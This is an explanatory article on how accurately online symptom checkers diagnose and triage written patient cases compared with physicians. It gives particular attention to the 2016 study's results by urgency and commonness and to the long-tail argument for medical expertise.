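# Physicians versus symptom checkers on written cases: how diagnostic accuracy varies with urgency and commonness

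## Symptom checkers, case vignettes, acuity and commonness

A symptom checker is a website or app that takes a person's symptoms and returns possible diagnoses, advice on how soon to seek care, or both. Researchers usually test these tools on short written patient cases, and in some studies physicians have diagnosed the same cases. The physicians' lead over the tools varies from case to case. The question of which kinds of case show the largest lead dates from a 2016 comparison of physicians with 23 symptom checkers. According to *Doc Versus Machine*, Harvard Medical School's news release on that study, the difference was greatest on more severe and less common conditions.

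### Three ways to build a symptom checker

In a decision tree, people write every question in advance, along with the question that follows each possible answer. England's National Health Service uses one for its 111 urgent-care line. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, a call opens with questions about consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting, and about a few conditions that callers tend to recognise themselves, such as a heart attack or stroke. If an answer is serious enough, the adviser sends an ambulance and the questions stop. Otherwise the adviser, who need not be a clinician, finds the main symptom on a body map. Each answer then determines the next question until the path ends in a level of care and a time frame. The public can follow the same tree online, where the NHS offers about 120 topics, handles one symptom at a time and warns users that they will not get a diagnosis.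 Because the urgent questions come first, a long questionnaire is mildly reassuring. Nobody calculates a probability, and a disease affects the outcome only if the writers had it in mind when they chose the questions.

A probabilistic symptom checker does calculate. Its developers store two kinds of number, how common each disease is and how often each disease produces each symptom, and the program combines them by Bayes' rule. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, described one such system, built by the London company Babylon Health, where most of them worked. They took disease frequencies from epidemiological data, adjusted for region and population, and asked several independent medical experts to estimate the symptom likelihoods. If one assumes that a single disease explains everything, as Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026),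 in *ProbMedTOD*, do for their own history-taking system, the calculation fits on one line:

score of a disease = its frequency in people with this patient's risk factors × the chance of each reported symptom given the disease × the chance that each denied symptom would be absent given the disease

Dividing each score by the total of all the scores gives a probability for each disease.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects uncommon conditions. Suppose disease A affects 1 in 100 of the people who use the tool and disease B affects 1 in 5,000. The patient reports a symptom that occurs in 20% of people with A and 90% of people with B. Disease A scores 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 and disease B scores 0.0002 × 0.9 = 0.00018, so A leads by eleven to one although the symptom fits B much better. The patient then mentions a second symptom, which occurs in 5% of people with A and 80% of people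 with B. The scores become 0.0001 and 0.000144, and B now ranks first with a probability of 59%. An uncommon disease can therefore rank first, but only if the second symptom comes up. This makes the choice of questions important, and Babylon's system generated the follow-up questions that would do most to confirm or exclude the diseases it was still considering.

Real patients can have more than one disease at once. A cough with twenty possible causes has over a million combinations of causes, each of which would need its own probability. Both systems reduce this to twenty probabilities, one per disease, with an assumption called noisy-OR. Under this assumption, every disease that is present has its own independent chance of producing the symptom, and the symptom is absent only if none of them produces it. If one disease causes a cough in 50% of patients and another in 40%, a patient with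 both will cough with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70%.

The starting frequencies deserve some suspicion because they depend on where the patients were counted. QMR-DT, an early diagnostic network, took its frequencies from about 192,000 patients discharged from US hospitals in 1984, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013). Pneumonia is much more likely to explain a cough in those patients than in people at home.

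Developers train a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment of a word, and then train it further towards answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. When someone describes their symptoms, the model produces its reply one fragment at a time, based on the description and the reply so far. It contains no hand-written decision tree or table of disease frequencies. Whatever it has learned about medicine, including how common diseases are, is spread across billions of numerical weights. Text is also a poor guide to disease frequency, since journals publish case reports largely because the cases are unusual.

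Saley and colleagues, who combined a small language model with a probabilistic network, give an example of the contrast. A patient has coughed for three weeks and recently started coughing up blood. Llama 3 8B, a small language model working alone, generated a follow-up question about headaches. The network gave tuberculosis a probability of 89%, and the combined system's next question was about chills and fever. The developers chose this example themselves, and a model of that size is far weaker than the ones most people now use, so the example provides little evidence about how well current language models diagnose.

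Language models accept a patient's own words, any number of symptoms at once, and a medical history if the user supplies one. But the same description can produce different answers on different occasions. The text can also be convincing when nothing in the case supports it, a concern that *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* raised in September 2026. Symptom checkers traditionally ran on rules, but newer ones increasingly include generative AI, as *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* noted in August 2026. Many people skip the dedicated tools altogether. OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week.

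### Vignettes and how researchers score them

Researchers usually test symptom checkers on vignettes, short written patient cases with an agreed correct answer, because real patients' diagnoses are seldom beyond dispute. Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) compiled 45 vignettes for the first systematic audit of symptom checkers, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, and later researchers have reused the set many times.

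Case writers often set the correct diagnosis in advance by picking a disease and inventing a patient who has it. For *Artificial Intelligence-Based Differential Diagnosis*, Chishti, Jaggi and colleagues (2020) had two experienced specialists write 90 cases this way, covering 15 causes of fever, and a third specialist check them. The correct level of urgency is harder to establish because it is a judgement about what the patient should do. In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) write that two physicians rated each case independently for the 2015 audit and then discussed their disagreements. Other research teams have relied on a single physician or on themselves. Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers* reports that when researchers gave one set of vignettes to independent physicians, opinion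 varied significantly depending on which group they consulted. Some of the errors reported in this literature are therefore probably differences of medical opinion. Kopka and Feufel recommend using two separate panels that discuss each case until they agree.

Physicians and tools both answer a vignette with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings, with the likeliest first. Take an invented case. A 46-year-old woman had knee surgery two weeks ago. Since this morning she has felt a sharp pain in the right side of her chest whenever she breathes in, and she is short of breath sitting down. The agreed answer is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A symptom checker returns this list:

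1. Pneumonia
2. Pulmonary embolism
3. Strained chest muscle

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the tool lists the correct diagnosis first, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis is among the first three. The tool fails this case on top-1 accuracy but passes on top-3. In a set of 45 cases, each pass adds about 2.2 percentage points to a tool's score. If the list had contained only "blood clot", somebody would have had to decide whether that counted as correct. For *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) wrote rules in advance for such decisions, covering synonyms and umbrella terms.

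Chishti and colleagues defend the looser measure because committing to a single diagnosis is often unsound without an examination or tests. The woman above might well have pneumonia. But top-3 accuracy ignores the quality of the other two entries, and a tool can raise its score by naming three very different diseases every time. Baker and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of listed conditions that are relevant, which in her case is one in three if only the target disease counts. Longer cut-offs make the problem worse. The 2015 audit also reported how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the first twenty, a measure that gives full credit for a correct answer in seventeenth place, where it is of little use to the patient.

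### Triage

Triage means deciding how soon and where a patient should be seen, which is a separate task from naming the disease. Semigran and colleagues used three levels: cases that need emergency care, such as pulmonary embolism; cases that need a clinician but are not emergencies, such as otitis media (a middle-ear infection); and cases that people can reasonably treat at home, such as a viral infection of the nose and throat. Symptom checkers use their own scales, which researchers have to convert to a common one. Babylon's, for example, had six levels, from calling an ambulance to self-care. Kopka and Feufel suggest counting "within a day" as non-emergency care, then repeating the analysis with it counted as emergency care to see whether the result changes.

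Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the reference answer calls for, such as telling the woman with the blood clot to see her doctor some time this week. Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than the reference answer calls for, such as sending someone with a cold to an emergency department. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) point out in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* that under-triage can be fatal, while over-triage mostly harms other people, who wait longer behind patients with no need for emergency care.

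The mix of cases affects which triage errors occur. No tool can over-triage an emergency or under-triage a self-care case, because these are the highest and lowest levels of the scale. A program that answered "emergency" to every case would get every emergency right but score only 33% on a set divided evenly among the three levels. Accuracy on emergencies is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy on minor cases.

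A tool can also give the right triage advice when its diagnosis is wrong. For each piece of advice, Babylon's system multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm the advice would lead to if the patient had that disease, then added up the results. It also added a penalty to urgent advice to discourage over-triage. Suppose it gave our patient a 60% chance of pneumonia, 25% of pulmonary embolism and 15% of a strained muscle, and that a week's delay does 20 units of harm in pneumonia, 100 in pulmonary embolism and none in a muscle strain. The expected harm of waiting is then 12 + 25 = 37 units. If immediate emergency care avoids that harm and carries a penalty of 10, the system sends the woman to hospital even though the wrong disease is at the top of its list. Baker and colleagues also describe fixed rules under which certain combinations of "red-flag" symptoms determine the advice,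 whatever their cause.

### Acuity and commonness

Acuity is how urgently a condition needs care. Commonness is how often physicians see it in practice. All four combinations exist:

| | Common | Uncommon |
|---|---|---|
| **High acuity** | Severe asthma attack | Tetanus |
| **Low acuity** | Common cold | Pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash that usually clears by itself within weeks |

People confuse acuity with commonness partly because the two are linked in everyday experience. Most of what a family doctor sees is neither dangerous nor unusual, and the diseases that kill within hours are rare. The link can be even stronger in a small set of vignettes. The 2016 comparison used 45 cases, 15 at each level of acuity. Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019), in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, report that the same 45 cases covered 26 common and 19 uncommon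 conditions.

Another example with invented figures shows how that can mislead. Suppose 12 of the 15 emergencies are uncommon, along with 5 of the middle group and 2 of the self-care cases, for a total of 19. Suppose also that physicians lead the tools by 50 points on every uncommon case and by 30 points on every common one, and that acuity makes no difference. The average lead is then 46 points on emergencies and about 33 on self-care cases. Anyone looking only at the split by acuity would conclude that physicians are especially valuable in emergencies, although commonness produced the whole effect. Comparing common with uncommon conditions within each level of acuity would fix this, but here the conclusion would rest on three common emergencies and two uncommon self-care cases, which are far too few. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, list samples that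 are too small among the three major faults of past accuracy studies.

"Uncommon" is also a much broader category than "rare" in the formal sense. In the 2016 comparison, a diagnosis counted as uncommon if it made up less than 0.3% of US ambulatory visits (visits by patients who are not staying in hospital). A physician who sees 20 patients a day for 250 days a year has 5,000 visits, and would see a condition just under that threshold about 15 times. A rare disease is one whose prevalence is below a legal or official threshold, which the European Union sets at 1 in 2,000 people. A doctor with 2,000 registered patients would expect one of them to have a disease right at that threshold, and most rare diseases are far less common. The two measures do not convert exactly, because one counts visits and the other counts people, and a single patient with a rare lifelong illness may come back every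 month. Even so, a general physician will have treated many of the conditions that vignette studies label uncommon, but will never knowingly have met a patient with most rare diseases.

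## The 2015 audit and the 2016 comparison with physicians

Semigran and colleagues ran 45 vignettes through 23 symptom checkers for an audit that *The BMJ* published in July 2015. Much the same team then gave those vignettes to physicians and published the comparison in October 2016 as a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The team did not rerun the symptom checkers for the letter, so all its data on them come from the audit and share the audit's weaknesses.

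### How the audit worked

The 2015 audit included symptom checkers that were free, open to the public, in English and broad enough to cover many kinds of illness. The team searched app stores and the web. Schmieding and colleagues, who followed the same approach in 2020, typed "symptom checker" and "medical diagnoses" into the stores and read the first 240 results, the same cut-off as in 2015. Unlike the 2015 team, they also dropped apps with poor reviews or fewer than 100,000 downloads. Wallace and colleagues' list of the tools in the 2015 audit therefore ranges from WebMD and the Mayo Clinic to Esagil and Steps2Care. The audit counted each tool equally, however many people used it.

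Only 19 of the 23 symptom checkers gave diagnoses. Comstock, in *BMJ: Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time on average*, counted 11 that gave both diagnoses and triage advice, eight that gave only diagnoses and four that gave only triage advice. The symptom checkers' diagnostic figures must come from those 19, although news coverage of the 2016 letter usually describes a comparison between physicians and all 23.

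The vignettes came from material for teaching health professionals and from a medical website whose content a panel of physicians supplies, according to *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, a later study that reused some of them. Three of the 45 had no single distinct diagnosis, which made answers harder to score as right or wrong, but this affected physicians and tools equally.

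Most of the original cases contained information that a patient could not have typed in. The same later study found only 12 with no physical examination or laboratory tests. The comparison with physicians used only history and symptoms. In the pulmonary embolism example from the previous section, the recent knee surgery and the pain on breathing in would stay, but a low oxygen reading taken in the clinic would be removed. The cases were still a doctor's account of a patient. Jason Maude, the founder of Isabel, one of the tested tools, had objected to this the day after the audit was published. His response, *Re: Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Maude, 2015), called the cases "very medical" and pointed out that many listed symptoms the patient did not have, which real users rarely enter. More than 90% of the cases that patients typed into Isabel consisted of four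 to six symptoms in everyday language. Maude had a commercial interest, but his objection is fair and applies to nearly every vignette study since.

Nineteen tools and 45 cases make 855 possible evaluations, of which the team recorded 770. The missing tenth could make the tools look more accurate than they are if they tend to skip cases they would have got wrong. In *How suitable are clinical vignettes for the evaluation of symptom checker apps?*, Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2023) re-analysed two well-known audits and found that, for triage, the tools selectively answered easier cases, which made their published accuracy too high. For diagnosis in the 2015 audit, any such effect is small. If all 85 missing evaluations had been failures, the tools' overall accuracy would have been about 31% instead of 34%.

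### What the tools got right

The tools listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of the 770 evaluations and in the first twenty in 58%. In the other 42%, the correct diagnosis was missing from a list that could run to twenty entries, so better ranking alone would not have corrected these errors.

In the 2015 audit, symptom checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 5% to 50% of cases and within the first twenty in 34% to 84%, according to *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*. KFF Health News' *The App Will See You Now* reports that the Mayo Clinic's tool listed it first in only 17% of cases but included it among twenty diagnoses in 76%. This made it one of the worst tools by the first measure but one of the better ones by the second. John Wilkinson, a physician who worked on the tool, told KFF Health News that the clinic was only trying to get the right diagnosis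 onto the list.

Accuracy fell as the cases became more urgent. According to Consultant360's *Online symptom-checkers are often wrong*, a Reuters Health report on the audit, the tools put the right diagnosis first 24% of the time in the 15 emergency cases and 40% of the time in non-urgent cases. They also did better on common diagnoses (38%) than on uncommon ones (28%).

Triage advice, unlike diagnosis, was more accurate in more urgent cases. It was right in 80% of emergencies, 55% of the middle group and 33% of self-care cases. In the 15 emergencies, an average tool sent the patient to emergency care 12 times but named the correct disease first fewer than four times. A tool can give the right advice with the wrong disease at the top of its list, as in the pulmonary embolism example, but much of this result comes from caution. One tool, iTriage, advised emergency care every time, and four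 of the 15 tools that gave triage advice never recommended self-care, so they got every self-care case wrong.

Schmieding and colleagues went back to the 2015 data and left those four out. Among the other 11 tools, accuracy on self-care cases rises to 46%, and accuracy on emergencies stays at 79%. Their breakdown of the errors is more informative than the percentages:

| What the tool advised | Emergencies (130 evaluations) | Non-emergencies (128) | Self-care cases (127) |
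|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 103 | 41 | 23 |
| Non-emergency care | 22 | 74 | 46 |
| Self-care | 5 | 13 | 58 |

The symptom checkers distinguished between levels of urgency to some extent, giving emergency advice in 79% of emergencies, 32% of non-emergencies and 18% of self-care cases. When they were wrong, they were nearly three times as likely to advise too much care as too little. Only five of 130 emergency evaluations ended with advice to stay at home, but this was the most dangerous type of error.

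I.M. Matters' *Online symptom checkers lacked diagnostic and triage accuracy in simulated cases* (2015) reports that when a tool suggested several places to seek care, the evaluators counted the most urgent. This would push the figures in the same direction, raising the score on emergencies and lowering it on self-care cases. The team defended the rule by saying that the most urgent suggestion nearly always came first, in which case the rule changed little.

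The triage accuracy of individual tools ranged from 33% (95% interval 19% to 48%) for the Mayo Clinic's to 78% (64% to 91%) for the Harvard Medical School Family Health Guide, which came from the researchers' own university. Tools owned by provider groups and physician associations gave the most accurate triage advice, followed by those from private companies, then those from health plans and governments. Tools built on the Schmitt or Thompson protocols, which nurses follow when advising callers by telephone, were also more accurate than the rest. These comparisons are not very reliable because each category contained so few tools.

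### Physicians on the same cases

The audit did not test physicians, so its 34% had no proper benchmark. Ateev Mehrotra, a Harvard health policy researcher who co-wrote the audit, told KFF Health News that the tools were about as accurate as the telephone lines that insurers and physician groups run, and better than a random internet search. The same article gave physicians' diagnostic accuracy as 85 to 90%, which corresponds to the usual estimate that they misdiagnose 10 to 15% of patients. Physicians in practice can examine people and order tests, so comparing their accuracy with that of a tool's first guess on a short written case makes the tool look worse than it should.

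The 2016 letter added the missing comparison with physicians by putting the 45 vignettes on Human Dx, a website and app where physicians work through cases and submit diagnoses. Between December 2015 and May 2016, 234 physicians solved at least one vignette. According to Healio's *Physicians 'vastly outperform' online symptom checkers in diagnostic accuracy* (2016), 211 of them (90%) had trained in internal medicine and 121 (52%) were residents or fellows, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training. Those from other specialties included paediatricians and family physicians.

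The physicians produced 1,105 answers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your phone may be smart, but your doctor still knows more* (2016). That averages fewer than five cases per physician and about 25 physicians per case; Harvard Medical School reports at least 20 physicians per case. The physicians typed their diagnoses as free text and ranked them by likelihood, as Doyle (2016) reported for Reuters Health in *Doctors Beat Online Symptom Checkers in Diagnosis Contest*. They had the same history and symptoms that had been entered into the symptom checkers. They did not know which cases on the platform belonged to the study, according to AJMC's *Physicians Outperform Online Symptom Checkers in Diagnosis Accuracy* (2016), so they are unlikely to have tried harder than usual.

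Physicians listed the correct diagnosis first in 72.1% of their answers, compared with 34.0% for the symptom checkers. Physicians had it among their first three diagnoses in 84.3% of answers, compared with 51.2% for the symptom checkers. AJMC reports similar accuracy for interns, for residents and fellows, and for attending physicians, who have finished their training.

The letter also reported that physicians were wrong in about 15% of cases, similar to earlier estimates of diagnostic error. In those cases, the correct disease was not among the physician's top three answers. The physicians' first choice was wrong 28% of the time. Which figure should count as the error rate is debatable, since a doctor with a real patient would go on to examine and test, but the agreement with earlier estimates depends on using the lower one.

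### The lead by acuity and commonness

The table gives top-1 accuracy for each kind of case. AJMC reported the figures for high-acuity and uncommon cases, and HealthDay (2016) reported those for low-acuity cases, such as conjunctivitis and sinusitis. The Los Angeles Times reported the figures for common conditions, rounded to whole numbers.

| Cases | Physicians | Symptom checkers | Physicians' lead (points) | Odds ratio |
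|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.1% | 34.0% | 38 | 5.0 |
| High acuity | 79.1% | 24.3% | 55 | 12 |
| Medium acuity (derived) | about 72% | about 37% | 35 | 4.4 |
| Low acuity | 65.3% | 40.5% | 25 | 2.8 |
| Uncommon | 75.5% | 28.1% | 47 | 8 |
| Common | about 70% | about 38% | 32 | 4 |

The medium-acuity row is calculated from the overall accuracy and the figures for the other two levels. Each level has 15 cases, so if each also drew about a third of the answers, the overall accuracy is the plain average of the three. For the tools, three times 34.0 is 102, and subtracting 24.3 and 40.5 leaves about 37%. The same calculation gives about 72% for physicians. For commonness, averaging the last two rows, weighted by their 19 and 26 cases, gives 72% for physicians and 34% for the tools, which agrees with the first row.

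The tools' score limits how large the physicians' lead can be in percentage points. When the tools score 40%, physicians can lead by at most 60 points, and when the tools score 24%, they can lead by up to 76. That extra room could in principle explain some of the wider gap on emergencies. The odds ratio, which divides the physicians' number of right answers per wrong answer by the tools' number, avoids this problem. On high-acuity cases, physicians gave 3.8 right answers for each wrong one (79.1 ÷ 20.9) and the tools gave 0.32 (24.3 ÷ 75.7), for an odds ratio of about 12. On low-acuity cases, the odds ratio was 2.8. The kinds of case fall in the same order on both measures, so the pattern does not depend on which one is used.

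The gap between physicians and symptom checkers widened with both urgency and rarity because the tools became less accurate and the physicians more accurate. From low-acuity to high-acuity cases, the tools' accuracy fell by 16 points while the physicians' rose by 14. From common to uncommon conditions, the tools lost about 10 points and the physicians gained 5 or 6. The tools' decline on uncommon conditions is unsurprising, but the physicians' improvement seems odd. Andrew Fine, a physician at Boston Children's Hospital who had no part in the study, suggested to Doyle that medical training may condition doctors to look for rare and dangerous diagnoses.

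Physicians were more accurate than the symptom checkers in every one of these groups. The tools did best on low-acuity cases, scoring 40.5% to the physicians' 65.3%. People often repeat that the tools were as good as doctors on common, minor conditions, and the wording of the early reports may have contributed to this misconception. Doyle wrote that the algorithms "were better at spotting less serious conditions and more common diagnoses". They were better at those than at serious and uncommon ones, but a hurried reader could take the sentence to mean better than doctors. Doyle also reported that physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first more often "for every case". If that means each of the 45 vignettes and not each category, the tools as a group did not outperform physicians on any single case.

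### How much 45 cases can establish

The audit's 95% interval for overall top-1 accuracy, 31% to 37%, is almost exactly the interval produced by treating the 770 evaluations as independent trials. They were not independent, because every tool was given the same 45 cases and a misleading symptom in one case would have caused many tools to err at once. Adding more physicians or tools makes the results for these 45 cases more precise, but gives no information about how a different 45 would have turned out. Anyone using the study to draw conclusions about emergencies or uncommon diseases in general needs that information.

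For that purpose the vignette has to be the unit. Each vignette then contributes a single number, the physicians' accuracy on that case minus the tools' accuracy on it. A rough 95% interval for the average lead is

average lead ± 2.1 × (standard deviation of the leads ÷ square root of the number of vignettes)

where the standard deviation measures how much the lead varies from one case to the next. Finding its true value would take the results case by case, so the figure here is an assumption. It cannot be very small. With about 25 physicians and 17 tools answering each case, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points even if all the cases were equally hard, and they were surely not. Suppose it is 25 points.

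| Cases | Vignettes | Physicians' lead (points) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High acuity | 15 | 55 | 41 to 69 |
| Low acuity | 15 | 25 | 11 to 39 |
| Uncommon | 19 | 47 | 35 to 59 |
| Common | 26 | 32 | 22 to 42 |

All four intervals are well above zero. The standard deviation would have to reach about 45 points before physicians' lead on low-acuity cases could plausibly be due to the choice of vignettes. We can therefore be reasonably confident that physicians were more accurate than the average tool on both minor and serious cases.

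Whether the lead depends on the kind of case is less certain, because a difference between two uncertain leads is more uncertain than either. The lead was 30 points larger on high-acuity than on low-acuity cases, and on the same assumption the interval for that difference runs from about 11 to 49 points. The standard deviation would have to be 40 for the lower end to reach zero. The lead was only 15 points larger on uncommon conditions than on common ones, with an interval from about 0 to 31 points. With a standard deviation of 30, that interval would clearly include zero. So the effect of acuity probably holds beyond these 45 cases, though its size is very uncertain, and the effect of commonness could be due to which diseases happened to be included.

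Healio and AJMC report the results by acuity and by commonness separately, and the previous section used invented figures to show how an effect of one could look like an effect of the other. If only commonness mattered, physicians would lead by 47 points on every uncommon case and 32 on every common one. Even if all 15 emergencies were uncommon and all 15 self-care cases were common, the lead would be only 15 points larger on emergencies than on self-care cases. The observed difference was 30 points, so commonness alone cannot easily explain the pattern by acuity.

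Acuity alone might explain why the physicians' lead was larger on uncommon conditions. Suppose the lead is 55 points on every emergency, 35 on every case in the middle group and 25 on every self-care case, whether or not the condition is common. In the mix of cases invented in the previous section, 12 emergencies, five middle cases and two self-care cases are uncommon. The average lead is then (12 × 55 + 5 × 35 + 2 × 25) ÷ 19, or about 47 points, on the uncommon cases and about 32 on the common ones, which matches the study's figures. If the uncommon cases were instead eight emergencies, six middle cases and five self-care cases, acuity would account for only about 4 of the 15 points between the two groups. The result on uncommon conditions, which people quote in favour of medical expertise, is therefore weaker than the result on acuity and may be partly or wholly a by-product of it.

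The vignettes also have a weakness as test items. In a good test, candidates who do well overall also tend to do well on each question. Kopka and colleagues checked this for triage in the two audits they re-analysed and found that many vignettes had a very weak relation to overall performance. Some had a negative one, meaning that the better tools did worse on that case. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* more broadly criticises researchers for often writing such cases without a standard method or theory. Poor items add noise, and a group of 15 cases is too small to average much of it out.

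### Which tools and which physicians

The best of the 19 tools scored well above the average. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* reports that the top three listed the correct diagnosis first in 43% to 50% of cases, with DocResponse the highest, and among their first three guesses in 67% to 71%. The physicians therefore led the best scores by about 22 points on the first guess and 13 on the first three, compared with 38 and 33 for the average tool.

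This means the low-acuity result may not hold for every tool. DocResponse scored 16 points above the average overall. If it was also 16 points above the average on self-care cases, which is a guess, it would have scored about 57% on them, against 65% for physicians. There were 15 self-care cases, each worth nearly 7 points, so the remaining gap is little more than one case. The average tool clearly did worse than physicians on minor conditions, but one or two tools could have come close.

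Comparing the best tool with the average physician is also biased, because some physicians are better than average too and the highest of 19 scores is partly luck. A tool that gets half of 45 cases right has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%, even before accounting for the bias from picking the top scorer. People looking for a symptom checker in 2015 also had no list of scores to choose from, so the average across the tools in the app stores may have been more relevant to them, though an average weighted by number of users would have been better.

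The symptom checker results in the 2016 letter date from 2014, in a market that changed quickly. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* reports 45.5% top-1 accuracy on the same vignettes for versions available in 2020, which is better but still far below the physicians' 72%. All of this testing predates ChatGPT, so the 2016 figures are not a sound estimate of what AI tools can do in 2026.

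The physicians had also chosen to spend time on a website diagnosing hypothetical patients, so they were probably better at it than the average doctor, or at least more practised with written cases. Other factors may have lowered their scores. Nine in ten had trained in internal medicine, a specialty that treats adults, and the vignettes included children. Half had not finished their training, though similar results at every level of seniority suggest this made little difference. It is unclear which influence was stronger. If self-selection raised the physicians' scores by several points, it would account for little of their overall 38-point lead but a noticeable part of their 25-point lead on low-acuity cases.

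Healio reports that one of the researchers held equity in the Human Diagnosis Project, the organisation that created Human Dx, and the Los Angeles Times lists the organisation among those the research team came from. A business that collects physicians' diagnoses benefits when physicians look accurate. There was little opportunity to bias the result, because the 45 cases and the symptom checkers' scores were published months before the first physician answered. However, the physicians answered in free text, so marking their answers required some judgement. Generous marking might explain a few points of their lead, but for it to explain all 38, more than half of the first answers marked correct would have to be wrong.

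## The long-tail argument for medical expertise

People quote the 2016 result on uncommon conditions because it fits a broader argument about what experts are for. Applied to diagnosis, the argument runs:

1. A small number of conditions accounts for most visits.
2. Tools such as symptom checkers handle those conditions adequately.
3. The many conditions that doctors seldom see, which together form the long tail, account for much of the harm from diagnostic errors.
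4. Physicians diagnose those conditions better than tools do.
5. Medical expertise therefore earns its keep mainly in the long tail.

Radiologists have made this argument most explicitly. Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, objected that researchers were comparing AI with radiologists on one disease or a handful, when a catalogue of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations. He wrote that AI could recognise horses but was far from recognising zebras, medical slang for unlikely diagnoses. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, called this the long-tail hypothesis, tested it on chest X-rays and found evidence against it.

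Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, trace the problem to the way developers train medical AI. Training usually minimises a model's average error over all patients. If a disease affects 1 in 1,000 of them, a model that misses every case loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to improve its detection of the disease. Azhir and colleagues support this with illustrative cases but do not measure the size of the effect.

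### How diagnoses are distributed in practice

There is good evidence that a few conditions account for a large share of visits. Lehto, Pitkälä and colleagues (2021), in *Do electronic reminders alter recorded diagnoses in primary care office-hours practices*, counted the diagnoses that physicians recorded at 1.5 million visits to public health centres in the Finnish city of Vantaa. Of the 1,586 diagnosis codes used, the 20 most common covered 43% of the visits. Colds and similar infections came first with 9.3%, followed by back pain with 5.3%. The other 1,566 codes each averaged about one visit in 2,750, but together they covered more than half of the visits.

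Fink, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency distribution of health disorders in primary care*, compared records from six general practices in Austria and Switzerland, the oldest from the 1950s. The 150 most common labels covered at least 80% of cases in every survey except the earliest. Each condition outside the top 150 made up less than 1 case in 1,000, which in one of the practices meant fewer than five a year. Hospital emergency admissions follow a similarly steep and stable frequency curve, according to *Assessing competence needs for doctors in the emergency department duty rosters*.

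The share of a doctor's cases that counts as uncommon depends on the cut-off. In one Austrian practice, the 50 most common labels covered 63.5% of cases between 2005 and 2009, and the next hundred averaged roughly 0.2% each. The 2016 study's cut-off of 0.3% would therefore fall near rank 50, which would make about a third of the cases uncommon. In *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, an Australian audit of symptom checkers, Hill, Sim and Mills (2020) cite 10% for general practice there. The two estimates use different ways of labelling illness, and the true share under the 2016 definition could be anywhere between them.

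Many of these labels are symptoms, such as cough or dizziness, rather than diseases. Such labels accounted for 29% of cases among the 50 most common labels in that Austrian practice. Fink and colleagues argue that dangerous conditions occur rarely but regularly in this group. Patients with rare conditions often present much like patients with common ones.

### Where the harm occurs

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that misdiagnosis of dangerous diseases kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. For each of 15 diseases, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share in which a missed or late diagnosis leads to serious harm. Four of the 15 show how the result varies:

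| Disease | New US cases a year | Missed or diagnosed late | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 96,000 | 35.6% | 21,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 |

Doctors are about 40 times as likely to miss a spinal abscess as a heart attack, so rare diseases can be especially dangerous for the individual patient. But spinal abscesses are so rare that they add little to the total harm from misdiagnosis. Five diseases (stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lungs, and lung cancer) cause 38.7% of all serious harms from misdiagnosis, and the 15 diseases together cause 50.7%.

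Some of the most harmful diseases could count as "uncommon" by the 2016 definition, although every doctor knows them well and nobody would call them rare. Americans make more than a billion healthcare visits a year, and 952,000 strokes amount to about 0.1% of them if each stroke counts once. Follow-up visits would raise that share, perhaps above 0.3%. The premise about harm is plausible if the long tail includes stroke. If it includes only formally rare diseases, the harm figures give the premise little support, but they do not rule it out, because Newman-Toker and colleagues extrapolated the harm outside their 15 diseases without breaking it down by disease.

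Findings from studies of individual errors are similarly mixed. *Types and origins of diagnostic errors in primary care settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) found 190 errors involving 68 diagnoses. Most were common conditions, with pneumonia the most frequent at 6.7%. *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls* covers 836 errors from malpractice claims, incident reports and discussions with specialists. The ten diagnoses doctors missed most often were all familiar ones, such as colorectal cancer and heart attack, but they accounted for only 187 of the errors, or 22%.

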